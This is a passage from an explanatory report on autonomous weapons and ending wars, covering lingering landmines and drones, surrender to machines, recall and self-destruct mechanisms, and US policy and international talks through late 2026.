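Not all of these casualties were post-war. The total includes those from unexploded shells and bombs, and Myanmar, which had the most casualties (1,891), was still at war. Syria, second with 1,602, is the clearest post-war case. Its figure rose by more than half after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and refugees returned to mined fields. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes a co-author of the report calling it "a post-war crisis". Syria and Afghanistan, where the main wars have ended, together account for 2,099 casualties, or 30% of the world total.

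The Monitor has recorded more than 170,000 casualties since 1999. This total combines the 165,724 reported in Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025) with the 2025 figure. At least 65 states have or may have mined land, and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that deminers declared less of it safe in 2025 than in 2024.

### From mines to drones

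An autonomous drone may be as hard to call off as a mine, but it differs in how far it can travel and how long it lasts. A minefield chart stays accurate unless mines break loose, but a record of where a drone started soon becomes little help in finding it, so even a defeated side that wanted to help could not tell the winner where to look. After a day, an underwater drone moving at 5 km an hour could be anywhere within 120 km of its starting point, a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Estonia. After ten days in open ocean, the circle would be 100 times larger.

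On the other hand, a drone runs out of power. The table gives rough figures for today's weapons.

| Weapon | Where is it after the ceasefire? | How long can it attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Buried landmine | Where someone laid it, unless floods or soil move it | Often decades |
| Anchored sea mine | Where someone laid it, unless it breaks loose | Months to decades, depending on its type and timers |
| Small battery-powered drone | Within a few tens of kilometres of its launch | Usually under an hour |
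| Long-range attack drone | Up to 2,000 km or so from its launch | Usually under a day |
| Landed drone that waits for a target | Within flying range of its launch, unmarked | Hours or days |
| Large underwater drone | In an area that grows every day | Weeks or months |

For the small flying drone, this limit largely solves the problem that mines create. If both sides stop launching, the last drone falls within the hour, though its explosive may still injure whoever picks it up. The underwater drone is closer to the German submarines of 1945, because it could miss a recall order and sink a ship days later. It would also have no captain to check the order with another boat, as U-234's captain did.

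Mobile weapons can also leave stationary ones behind. Ukraine has used drone-delivered mines, according to Human Rights Watch, and those mines stay active after the drone has gone. Both the Ukrainian and Russian armies have landed drones beside roads to wait for vehicles, so a drone with its motors off can serve as a short-lived mine.

If drones could fly for only a limited time, governments could allow for that delay in a ceasefire, as Japan's government did when it estimated how many days its order would need to reach each front. If the last drones took off at noon and could fly for six hours, the two sides could agree that attacks before six o'clock would not break the truce. The enemy would have to believe the six-hour figure, but a government planning one more attack would have a reason to overstate it.

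## Can soldiers surrender to a machine?

A government's surrender takes effect only if its forces obey, whereas a soldier can surrender without orders but needs an enemy who notices and stops shooting. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones and ground robots several times, and in the cases reported in enough detail to judge, a person was watching through the machine's camera. It is much less certain that anyone could surrender to a weapon with no person monitoring it.

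### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 40 bans denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Article 37 bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing his trust in the laws of war, for example by faking surrender.

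The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) finds enough agreement among military manuals to treat the protection of surrendered soldiers as customary law. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes killing or wounding them a war crime, according to DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of armed forces.

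Buchan proposes a three-part test for surrender. The soldier must do something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, it must be reasonable in the circumstances to expect the enemy to notice, and he must submit unconditionally to the enemy's authority. The enemy then has to stop attacking him but does not have to take him prisoner.

No treaty specifies how a person must signal surrender. In a commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, a group that publishes material on international criminal law, the lawyer Michael Cottier says that attackers must act on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The owner of a weapon with a poor camera might use this standard to argue that nobody could have seen the raised hands. But Article 41 also covers a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. A government that chose to send a weapon unable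 to recognise surrender would have trouble using that inability as an excuse.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, examined the problem in detail in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). His argument concerns ethics more than law.

1. It is wrong to attack soldiers who have surrendered, and the practice of accepting surrender saves lives on both sides.
2. A weapon that can find soldiers may still be unable to tell what they are doing. It might find them by looking for a human-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. To recognise surrender, it would have to detect that a soldier had dropped the gun, left cover and raised his hands.
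3. The signs vary. A tank crew turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. The weapon therefore has to infer an intention, sometimes from behaviour its designers did not foresee.
4. The intention may be false. If a weapon spares everyone who makes a certain sign, soldiers can make the sign when it arrives and pick up their guns when it leaves.
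5. Until machines can handle all this reliably, using them is ethically doubtful wherever they are likely to meet people trying to surrender, unless a person can take responsibility for checking.

There is also disagreement about how reliably a machine must recognize surrender. Sparrow considers three standards: doing as well as soldiers actually do in battle, doing as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and being almost perfect. He does not choose between them, but he expected that in some settings machines would not meet even the lowest standard for years.

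The second step has weakened since 2015. Software that locates a person's limbs in video is now common, so a drone with a clear view could probably detect raised hands, though smoke, darkness and distance still make this harder. The third and fourth steps have weakened less, because a sharper picture does not show whether a man with his hands up intends to surrender, or whether a man lying still is wounded or hiding.

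Sparrow also points out that a machine may have no way to take prisoners. Soldiers who surrendered to it could legitimately rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if no troops were near enough to collect them. Attackers who knew this might come to suspect every surrender to a machine.

### Missed surrenders and false ones

A designer can adjust how readily a weapon classifies someone as surrendering. Suppose it encounters 1,000 soldiers, of whom 100 are surrendering and 900 are still fighting. A strict setting misses 40% of real surrenders but mistakes only 1% of fighters for surrendering soldiers. A middle setting makes each error 10% of the time. A cautious setting misses only 2% of surrenders but wrongly spares 40% of fighters. The last column assumes that 300 of the fighters learn the surrender sign and fake it, and that the software cannot distinguish them from soldiers who are really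 surrendering.

| Setting | Surrendering soldiers attacked | Fighters spared | Fighters spared if 300 fake surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 9 | 186 |
| Middle | 10 | 90 | 330 |
| Cautious | 2 | 360 | 534 |

All the rates are invented, but they show why an army might not choose the setting that kills the fewest people who have given up. Even if nobody faked surrender, the cautious weapon would spare 458 soldiers, and only 98 of them, about one in five, would really be surrendering. A commander who saw those results would be tempted to tighten the setting, and faking would increase the temptation still further. Under the strict setting, faking raises the number of fighters spared from 9 to 186, and a commander might respond by telling the engineers to make the weapon ignore the sign altogether. The weapon would then attack all 100 soldiers who were really surrendering.

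The ban on perfidy should discourage soldiers from faking surrender, but it may be hard to enforce when they fool a machine. Sparrow notes that nobody may find out unless the weapon records or transmits what happened. He calls such a trick illegal, but Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, so a soldier who faked surrender only to destroy a robot could argue that he had harmed no one.

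### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow judges a weapon that cannot recognise surrender by how long it operates alone and how freely it selects targets. A tightly constrained weapon strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets already under observation, so the person who launches it can check them for signs of surrender. Sparrow compares it to a torpedo, which may run for as long as 40 minutes. If the target ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow considers the sinking a tragedy but not a war crime.

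A weapon on a long leash might be an underwater drone that attacks any military ship in a wide area, without anyone checking the ship before it strikes. Sparrow accepts that using such a weapon might be permissible if the chance of hitting a surrendered target were low enough, but he still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that could strike months later whether or not the target had surrendered. He also thinks that launching it may amount to denying quarter, depending on whether the ban on denying quarter only forbids armies to refuse surrender deliberately or also requires them to preserve the opportunity to surrender.

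The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut fits neither description well. The drones flew only briefly, but the software chose every target. No operator was watching, so nobody would know if the soldiers who reportedly died had raised their hands.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that missiles and artillery shells cannot accept surrender either. Attackers also generally do not have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they fire. This is a good reply for weapons under close human control, since a shell usually lands within a minute or two of a decision to fire at a particular place. It is less convincing for a drone that spends a day searching, although armies sometimes shell areas that nobody is watching.

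Another reply is that a machine can take risks that a soldier would not. A frightened infantryman may shoot at an ambiguous movement, whereas a robot can wait, and its owner loses only equipment if the surrender is a trick. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended autonomous weapons partly on these grounds. In the example above, this argument favors the cautious setting. But some of the 360 fighters that setting spared might later shoot at people, and a small drone with a few minutes of battery left cannot wait long to see what a man does next.

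A weapon could also refer the judgment to a person. Sparrow objects that if it does this only when the software reports low confidence, it will miss the cases where the software reports high confidence but is wrong. Referring every judgment requires a working radio link and gives up the speed and independence that made autonomy attractive. The Zaporizhzhia drones reportedly had no radio link, so they could not have referred any judgment to a person.

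Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but Sparrow doubts that militias would have them. Weapons would still have to recognise raised hands and white flags, or a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender. Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to settings where the problem hardly arises, such as combat between aircraft, which have no widely accepted way to surrender, or attacks on submerged submarines.

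He gave less weight to letting autonomous weapons attack only other machines, because he thought such weapons would have little military use. That judgement now looks dated. Ukraine planned to build more than 20,000 ground robots in 2026, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, which is based on a *Forbes* article. In November, Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, described an attack by 28 armed robots that Russian drones defeated. A weapon that struck only armed robots like these would not have to recognise surrender, but it would have to distinguish them from ground robots carrying wounded soldiers, who are also *hors de combat*.

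### Who was watching?

The best-known early case dates from the 1991 Gulf War. An unarmed Pioneer drone from the battleship USS *Wisconsin* flew over Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, where Iraqi troops had learned that its arrival meant shelling. Some waved white cloths at it. Sailors watching the video on the ship understood the gesture, so the drone did not have to decide anything itself.

In late 2022 Ukraine published instructions for surrendering to a drone. Russian soldiers could make arrangements through a hotline, then put down their weapons, raise their hands and follow the drone to Ukrainian troops. The procedure depends on a pilot who can see them. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench gestured to a drone that had been attacking him, pleading with its operators to stop. The operators understood him, although his gestures matched no agreed signal. They dropped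 a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did.

Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade says it took prisoners using only machines in the summer of 2025. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Člověk nebyl potřeba. Poprvé celý útok a zajetí provedly jen stroje*, the brigade attacked Russian bunkers in the Kharkiv region with explosive drones and ground robots. When another robot approached a damaged shelter, the remaining Russians surrendered. The operators decided to accept the surrender, and one said on video that he thought they were behaving humanely. Drones led the prisoners away, but Ukrainian soldiers detained them.

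The commander, Mykola Zinkevych, appears to have described the same operation to CNN. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, quote him as saying his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired", which is hard to reconcile with the exploding drones unless he meant gunfire. They add that his claim to a historical first is difficult to corroborate. A pilot miles away controlled the machines, and Zinkevych said that a human must always make the final decision.

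In January 2026 *Forbes* described a video of three Russians leaving a building and surrendering to an armed ground robot. Soha's report says such robots are remotely controlled. In April President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had taken a position without infantry for the first time in the war. Dagens' *Robots take the lead in Ukraine’s latest battlefield move* notes that officials did not say where or for how long the machines fought, so he may have meant the 2025 operation. The robots in that account were also remotely controlled.

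The largest claim came that autumn, when Ukraine's Third Army Corps said it had captured more than 250 Russians during Operation Vivaldi. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that operators in distant command centres controlled the ground robots. The corps's video, which CNN could not verify, shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners. *Operation Vivaldi*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes infantry advancing alongside the machines, so the robots did not take the prisoners alone.

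These cases are therefore evidence that soldiers can surrender through a machine to a person, but they are little evidence of whether soldiers can surrender to software. They also show how long a surrender can take when the captors are far away. Cottier, in a passage quoted by Case Matrix Network, explains that the law protects soldiers after they give up and before they come into the enemy's power. A man following a drone across open ground may spend much of an hour in between, and an autonomous weapon searching the same fields might find him before he reaches anyone.

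### Why the winning side should care

Buchan argues that soldiers have no incentive to surrender without a guarantee of safety and will fight to the death. Germany's experience in the Second World War supports him. In June 1941 its high command ordered troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers. Field commanders complained that the order was stiffening Soviet resistance, and Hitler suspended it the following year.

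Autonomous drones could have a similar effect even if most drones still had pilots, because a soldier on the ground cannot easily tell them apart. Suppose he has a 90% chance of surviving if he raises his hands to a piloted drone, a 10% chance with an autonomous one, and a 50% chance if he stays hidden. If a share *a* of the drones overhead is autonomous, surrender is the safer choice only when

0.9 × (1 − *a*) + 0.1 × *a* > 0.5,

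which means that *a* must be below half. With one drone in five autonomous, he has a 74% chance if he surrenders. With three in five, he has 42% and should stay hidden. What matters is the share he believes to be autonomous, so Russian officers could discourage surrender by telling their men that nobody is watching.

Fear of the enemy's weapons is only part of a soldier's decision whether to surrender. The prisoners from Operation Vivaldi blamed hunger, exhaustion and threats from their own commanders, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi*. Their statements are weak evidence because they were made on video released by their captors. Even hungry, exhausted soldiers will hesitate to leave cover if they expect to die when they do.

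Using robots also changes the attackers' incentives. Infantry who accept a surrender avoid a fight in which some of them might die. If robots are doing the fighting, accepting a surrender may save only robots, so a beaten soldier has less to offer in return for his life. His captors could still question him or exchange him for other prisoners, but only if someone comes to fetch him.

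## How can a weapon be made to stop, and what have states agreed?

A ceasefire protects soldiers only if the weapons targeting them also stop. Engineers can build several ways of stopping into a weapon, but each requires its owner to give up something they want while the war continues.

| Means of stopping | How it works | When it fails | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall link | The weapon receives a stop order, usually by radio | The enemy jams the signal, the weapon is out of range, or nobody has the codes | An enemy may forge the order |
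| Time limit | A timer or a dying battery ends the attack | The timer breaks | The weapon may expire before it finds a target |
| Geographic limit | The weapon turns back or switches off at a boundary | The weapon misjudges its position | Targets are safe once they cross the boundary |
| Stand-down on lost contact | The weapon stops attacking if it hears nothing from its owner for a set period | The weapon mistakes another signal for its owner's | An enemy can disarm it by jamming |
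| Destruction after launch | A radio command sets off a charge or crashes the weapon | As for the recall link, or the charge is faulty | Extra weight, and the risk that an enemy sends the command |

Standing down when contact is lost seems the safest default, because the weapon needs no signal to stop. But an army facing heavy jamming would want this default least. If Russian and Ukrainian drones gave up whenever they lost contact, instead of relying on their target recognition, a jammer would stop them all.

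A geographic limit works only if the weapon's navigation is accurate. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed that it had used false satellite signals to make the aircraft land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. If the Iranian claim was true, the same method could take an armed drone across a boundary that its software was supposed to enforce.

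A time limit works without a message from the operator, so it suits a weapon that has no radio. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that once jamming has cut a drone off from its operators, their legal liability depends only on what they entered before launch. Those entries are also their last chance to decide when the drone will stop.

### Two thousand weapons and a timer

Suppose a government agrees to a ceasefire while 2,000 of its weapons are active, and broadcasts a stop order. If 90% of them receive it, the other 200 keep attacking. Now suppose each weapon also has a timer that ends its attack 12 hours after launch and works 99% of the time. Twelve hours into the ceasefire, about two of the 200 are still dangerous. The timer helps so much because it fails for different reasons from the radio, which can be jammed.

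The 200 weapons can still kill people in the meantime. If their owner launched them evenly over the 12 hours before the ceasefire, half will expire within six hours, and the danger will fall steadily after that.

Two failures is also only an average. If the timers fail for unrelated reasons, more than five failures would be unusual. But the 1% might be the chance of a software error that all the timers share. In that case, either every timer would work or all 200 weapons would go on attacking.

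Mechanisms of this kind have performed badly in war. The United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing landmines during the 1991 Gulf War. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 that had not destroyed themselves, about 1.7% of all those scattered.

### Proving that a stop order is real

An enemy who could fake a stop order could disable the weapons, so the owner has to build them to accept only authenticated orders. But if the authentication is too strict, the weapons may reject a genuine order from a government whose officials are dead or have lost their codes. A similar problem arose with Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier who fought on in the Philippines until 1974 and would accept an order to stop only from his former commander.

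In the simplest system, the weapon stores a long random number and stops when it receives the same number. An enemy who captures an unexploded drone might read the number from its memory, then use it to stop every other drone that shares it. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The owner signs orders with a secret key, and each weapon carries only a matching key for checking signatures. An enemy who takes a weapon apart therefore finds nothing that would help forge an order.

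An enemy could still reuse an old stop order. If a government stopped its drones for a truce in March and fighting resumed in April, the enemy could broadcast a recording of the March order to stop them again. Engineers can prevent this by putting the date in each order and making the weapon reject any that is out of date. But a weapon whose clock has drifted may then reject a current order.

Governments can also divide the power to stop weapons among several people, so that an enemy gains little from one traitor or one stolen computer. Suppose five officials each hold one part of the stop code, and the enemy has a 10% chance of stealing any given part. Early in the war, the government has an 80% chance of reaching each official. By the end, after strikes on its command posts, that chance has fallen to 50%. The table shows the effect of requiring more parts to stop the weapons.

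| Parts needed | Chance that the enemy can forge the order | Chance that the owner can send it early in the war | Chance that the owner can send it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 99% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% | 3% |

A government choosing in peacetime might well settle on three parts, which keeps the risk of forgery below 1% and works 94% of the time at first. By the end of the war, it would have only an even chance of calling off its weapons. These figures are invented and assume that the officials' fates are independent. If three of them shared a bunker, one bomb could make the order impossible to send.

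During the fighting, a weapon's owner worries mainly that the enemy will forge an order to stop. Once both governments want to stop, a weapon that ignores a genuine order is a problem for both. The losing side could then give the winner its codes as part of the surrender, and the winner could broadcast the order from transmitters that still work. The risk for the loser is that, if the talks later collapsed, the winner could use the codes to stop any weapons that still accepted them.

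Codes do not help if someone blocks the signal. A faction that wanted the war to continue could jam the frequency its own government was using to send the order to stop.

### Frankel's plan to destroy missiles in flight

American nuclear planners faced the same choice. Test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if the missile went off course. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to put such explosives in operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who says the command feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. General Thomas Power, who led the command from 1957 to 1964, warned that a recall or self-destruct device would let enemy agents "dud" the weapons.

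The physicist Sherman Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that engineers could make a secure system for destroying nuclear missiles after an unauthorized launch. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any of their nuclear weapons involved in an accident that could start a war. But the United States had never built a way to do this for a missile in flight, and he could find no official study of the idea.

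1. **Detection.** Sensors near the silos, and satellites that register a rocket's heat, detect the launch.
2. **Decision.** The people with authority to order a launch decide whether to abort it. If they have delegated that authority to a lower command, the power to destroy the missile goes with it.
3. **Signal.** Satellites relay a secret code to the missile. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter would be enough.
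4. **Destruction.** The missile or its warhead blows up, preferably in space.
5. **Notification.** The owner gives the target country the missile's position and path, so that it can check that the missile is gone.

The target needs that proof because it might fire back before the missile arrives. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper and simpler, but the target would still see the missile coming. Radar could detect the effects of ordinary explosives, but a government could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact. Frankel's most convincing option was to set off the warhead at very low power, far above the earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards empty ocean, climb to where radar could detect it and switch on a beacon.

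Frankel then addressed the fear that an enemy would steal or guess the code. A code of 32 ones and zeros has about 4.3 billion possible values. If a missile accepts only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random has roughly a one in 43 million chance of destroying it. New codes would be random numbers, encrypted with a key that the owner used only once, so intercepting one message would not help an enemy decrypt the next. Separate centres could each hold some of the codes, or parts of a code, so that a single spy could not disarm the whole force.

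Frankel accepted that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage. But McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel therefore added a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct system. A president who had irrevocably decided on nuclear war could send this code to the missiles, which would make a stolen destruct code useless.

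This answers Strategic Air Command's objection well, but it means the system can stop only launches that nobody authorised. If a president ordered an attack, sent the second code and then received an offer of surrender, the missiles would fly on. That matters little when the flight lasts 30 minutes, because governments could hardly agree on terms so quickly. But on an underwater drone that patrols for six weeks, the same feature would disable the recall link throughout the period in which the two sides might make peace.

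Retired submarine commanders disliked the plan mainly because extra equipment could make their missiles more complex and less reliable. They objected even more to electronic locks that would stop a crew from firing without a code. The United States had not fitted such locks to the nuclear weapons on its ships and submarines. If they had to choose, some commanders preferred the destruct system to the locks because it would leave the decision to fire with them.

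Frankel also saw a use for his system if a government planned to retaliate before enemy warheads landed. The government could launch, then use about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. He recognised that a president might be tempted to launch missiles as a bluff, but thought that unrealistic. The greater danger is probably that an enemy that saw the missiles approaching would have to decide whether to fire back before it knew whether Washington would destroy them.

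*Strategic Defenses*, an analysis of American missile defence, judged that steps such as fitting missiles with devices to destroy them after launch would be far cheaper and more reliable than a system to shoot down accidental launches. Even so, no country appears to have fitted such devices to its operational nuclear missiles. The case for them is stronger with cheap drones. A government might lose its main protection against attack if an enemy used a stolen code to destroy its nuclear missiles, but it could usually replace 500 drones lost the same way, so it can accept the risk of making drones easier to stop.

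### What the law requires of mines

The most exact international rules on stopping a weapon concern landmines. They are in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that governments consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inert, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

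Out of 2,000 mines, the protocol allows 200 to remain after a month and two after four months. These are the same numbers as in the ceasefire example, for the same reason. Engineers would find it easier to combine a mechanism that works 90% of the time with another that works 99% of the time than to build a single one that works 99.9% of the time, as long as one failing does not make the other more likely to fail. Neither mechanism needs a message, so an enemy has no message to forge.

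For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". It does not cover mines used against ships at sea, which fall under the 1907 convention. The protocol was not written with drones in mind, but it defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes when a person or vehicle is present or comes close. A drone that lands by a road and waits for a truck arguably fits that definition.

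### Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

The most detailed public standard for autonomous weapons more generally is one the United States set for itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If the weapon cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching off the weapon's functions. The design must also protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm interference could cause.

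These rules are permissive. The directive sets no maximum duration, so a weapon that patrols for six weeks could comply if its commander intended it to patrol that long. It does not require weapons to have a recall link or to stand down when they lose contact. The 2012 version prohibited uncrewed vehicles with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets by themselves after losing contact, but the 2023 version omits this rule. The directive also excludes mines, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive its special review of new autonomous weapons for urgent military need.

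The text may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked the Pentagon in a letter how it would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgement (Gallego, 2026; DefenseScoop, *lawmaker questions pentagons plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but by late November the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

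In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

The directive lists a similar ability among its principles for AI. Both texts address unintended behaviour, such as a drone attacking the wrong building. A drone that keeps attacking because a ceasefire order never reached it is doing what its designers intended, so neither principle clearly requires its owner to be able to stop it.

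### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's wording was narrower. It still allowed software to analyse warnings or recommend targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire. The statement did not cover conventional weapons or include a way to check compliance, and Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, was not part of it.

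Even this limited statement followed difficult talks in Switzerland earlier that year. Chinese officials there dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to people who attended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally viewed American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House referred to "SI incidents" (for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term), while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage mentions weapons. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports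 that the two countries also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the channel.

The United States and China have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both countries' leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

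If the channel covered weapons, a military could report its own stray drone without waiting for a company to come forward. The other side would still have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In a flash war, the drones could also finish fighting before anyone called.

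### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments discussed a wider agreement at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

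The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The conference's decision creates no new restrictions by itself, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

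In 2023 the expert group had already concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, area and scale of these weapons' operation. That could become a rule on stopping only if the new instrument included numerical limits. The mine protocol shows that governments can agree on numbers of days and failure rates, but mines were a familiar weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

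### An agreement on autonomous incidents

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed a less ambitious autonomous-incidents agreement, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. After a series of collisions and near misses, the American and Soviet navies had promised to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulating attacks and use agreed signals. Their officers also met regularly to discuss incidents. A version for uncrewed ships and aircraft would set rules for how they behaved near the other side's forces, without limiting how many a country built. It would also reduce doubt about whether a strange move was deliberate.

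The 1972 agreement needed no inspectors, because each navy could watch the other's ships. The table covers five rules that a new agreement might contain and how well each side could check them by watching the other.

| Possible rule | Could the other side check it? | Why a government might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vessels give way to crewed ones | Yes, by watching them | An enemy could use small crewed boats to push them aside |
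| A light or radio signal shows that a vessel is operating autonomously | It could see the signal, but not whether the signal was true | The signal would show which vessels an enemy could sink without killing anyone |
| Vessels wait before returning fire | Only after an incident, and new software could change it | An enemy would know how long it had to attack freely |
| Every weapon obeys a stop order | Only in a demonstration, or by inspecting the weapon | Inspectors might learn how to block or forge the order |
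| Both sides share recordings after an incident | Partly, by comparing them with its own | Recordings would reveal how good the sensors were |

The rules that matter most for ending a war, such as a requirement that weapons can be recalled, are the hardest to verify. A weapon with a working recall link looks the same as one without it until someone sends a recall order. Even a successful demonstration would show little about whether weapons launched later could be recalled.

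The navies of 1972 also had a stronger reason to comply. A captain who sailed too close to a Soviet destroyer put his own crew in danger and could expect similar treatment later. If two uncrewed boats collide, their owners lose only equipment. China may also object to making American patrols near its coast safer, since its officials have long complained about them. Some governments may want to keep the option of ordering an attack and blaming the software.

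Rules about visible behaviour, such as right of way, minimum distances and agreed signals, therefore have the best chance. They could prevent some accidental clashes without anyone revealing their code. For stopping weapons, physical limits would be easier to check than software. A government could promise that none of its small drones would fly for more than 40 minutes, and an enemy that captured a few could test the promise by measuring the drones' batteries.
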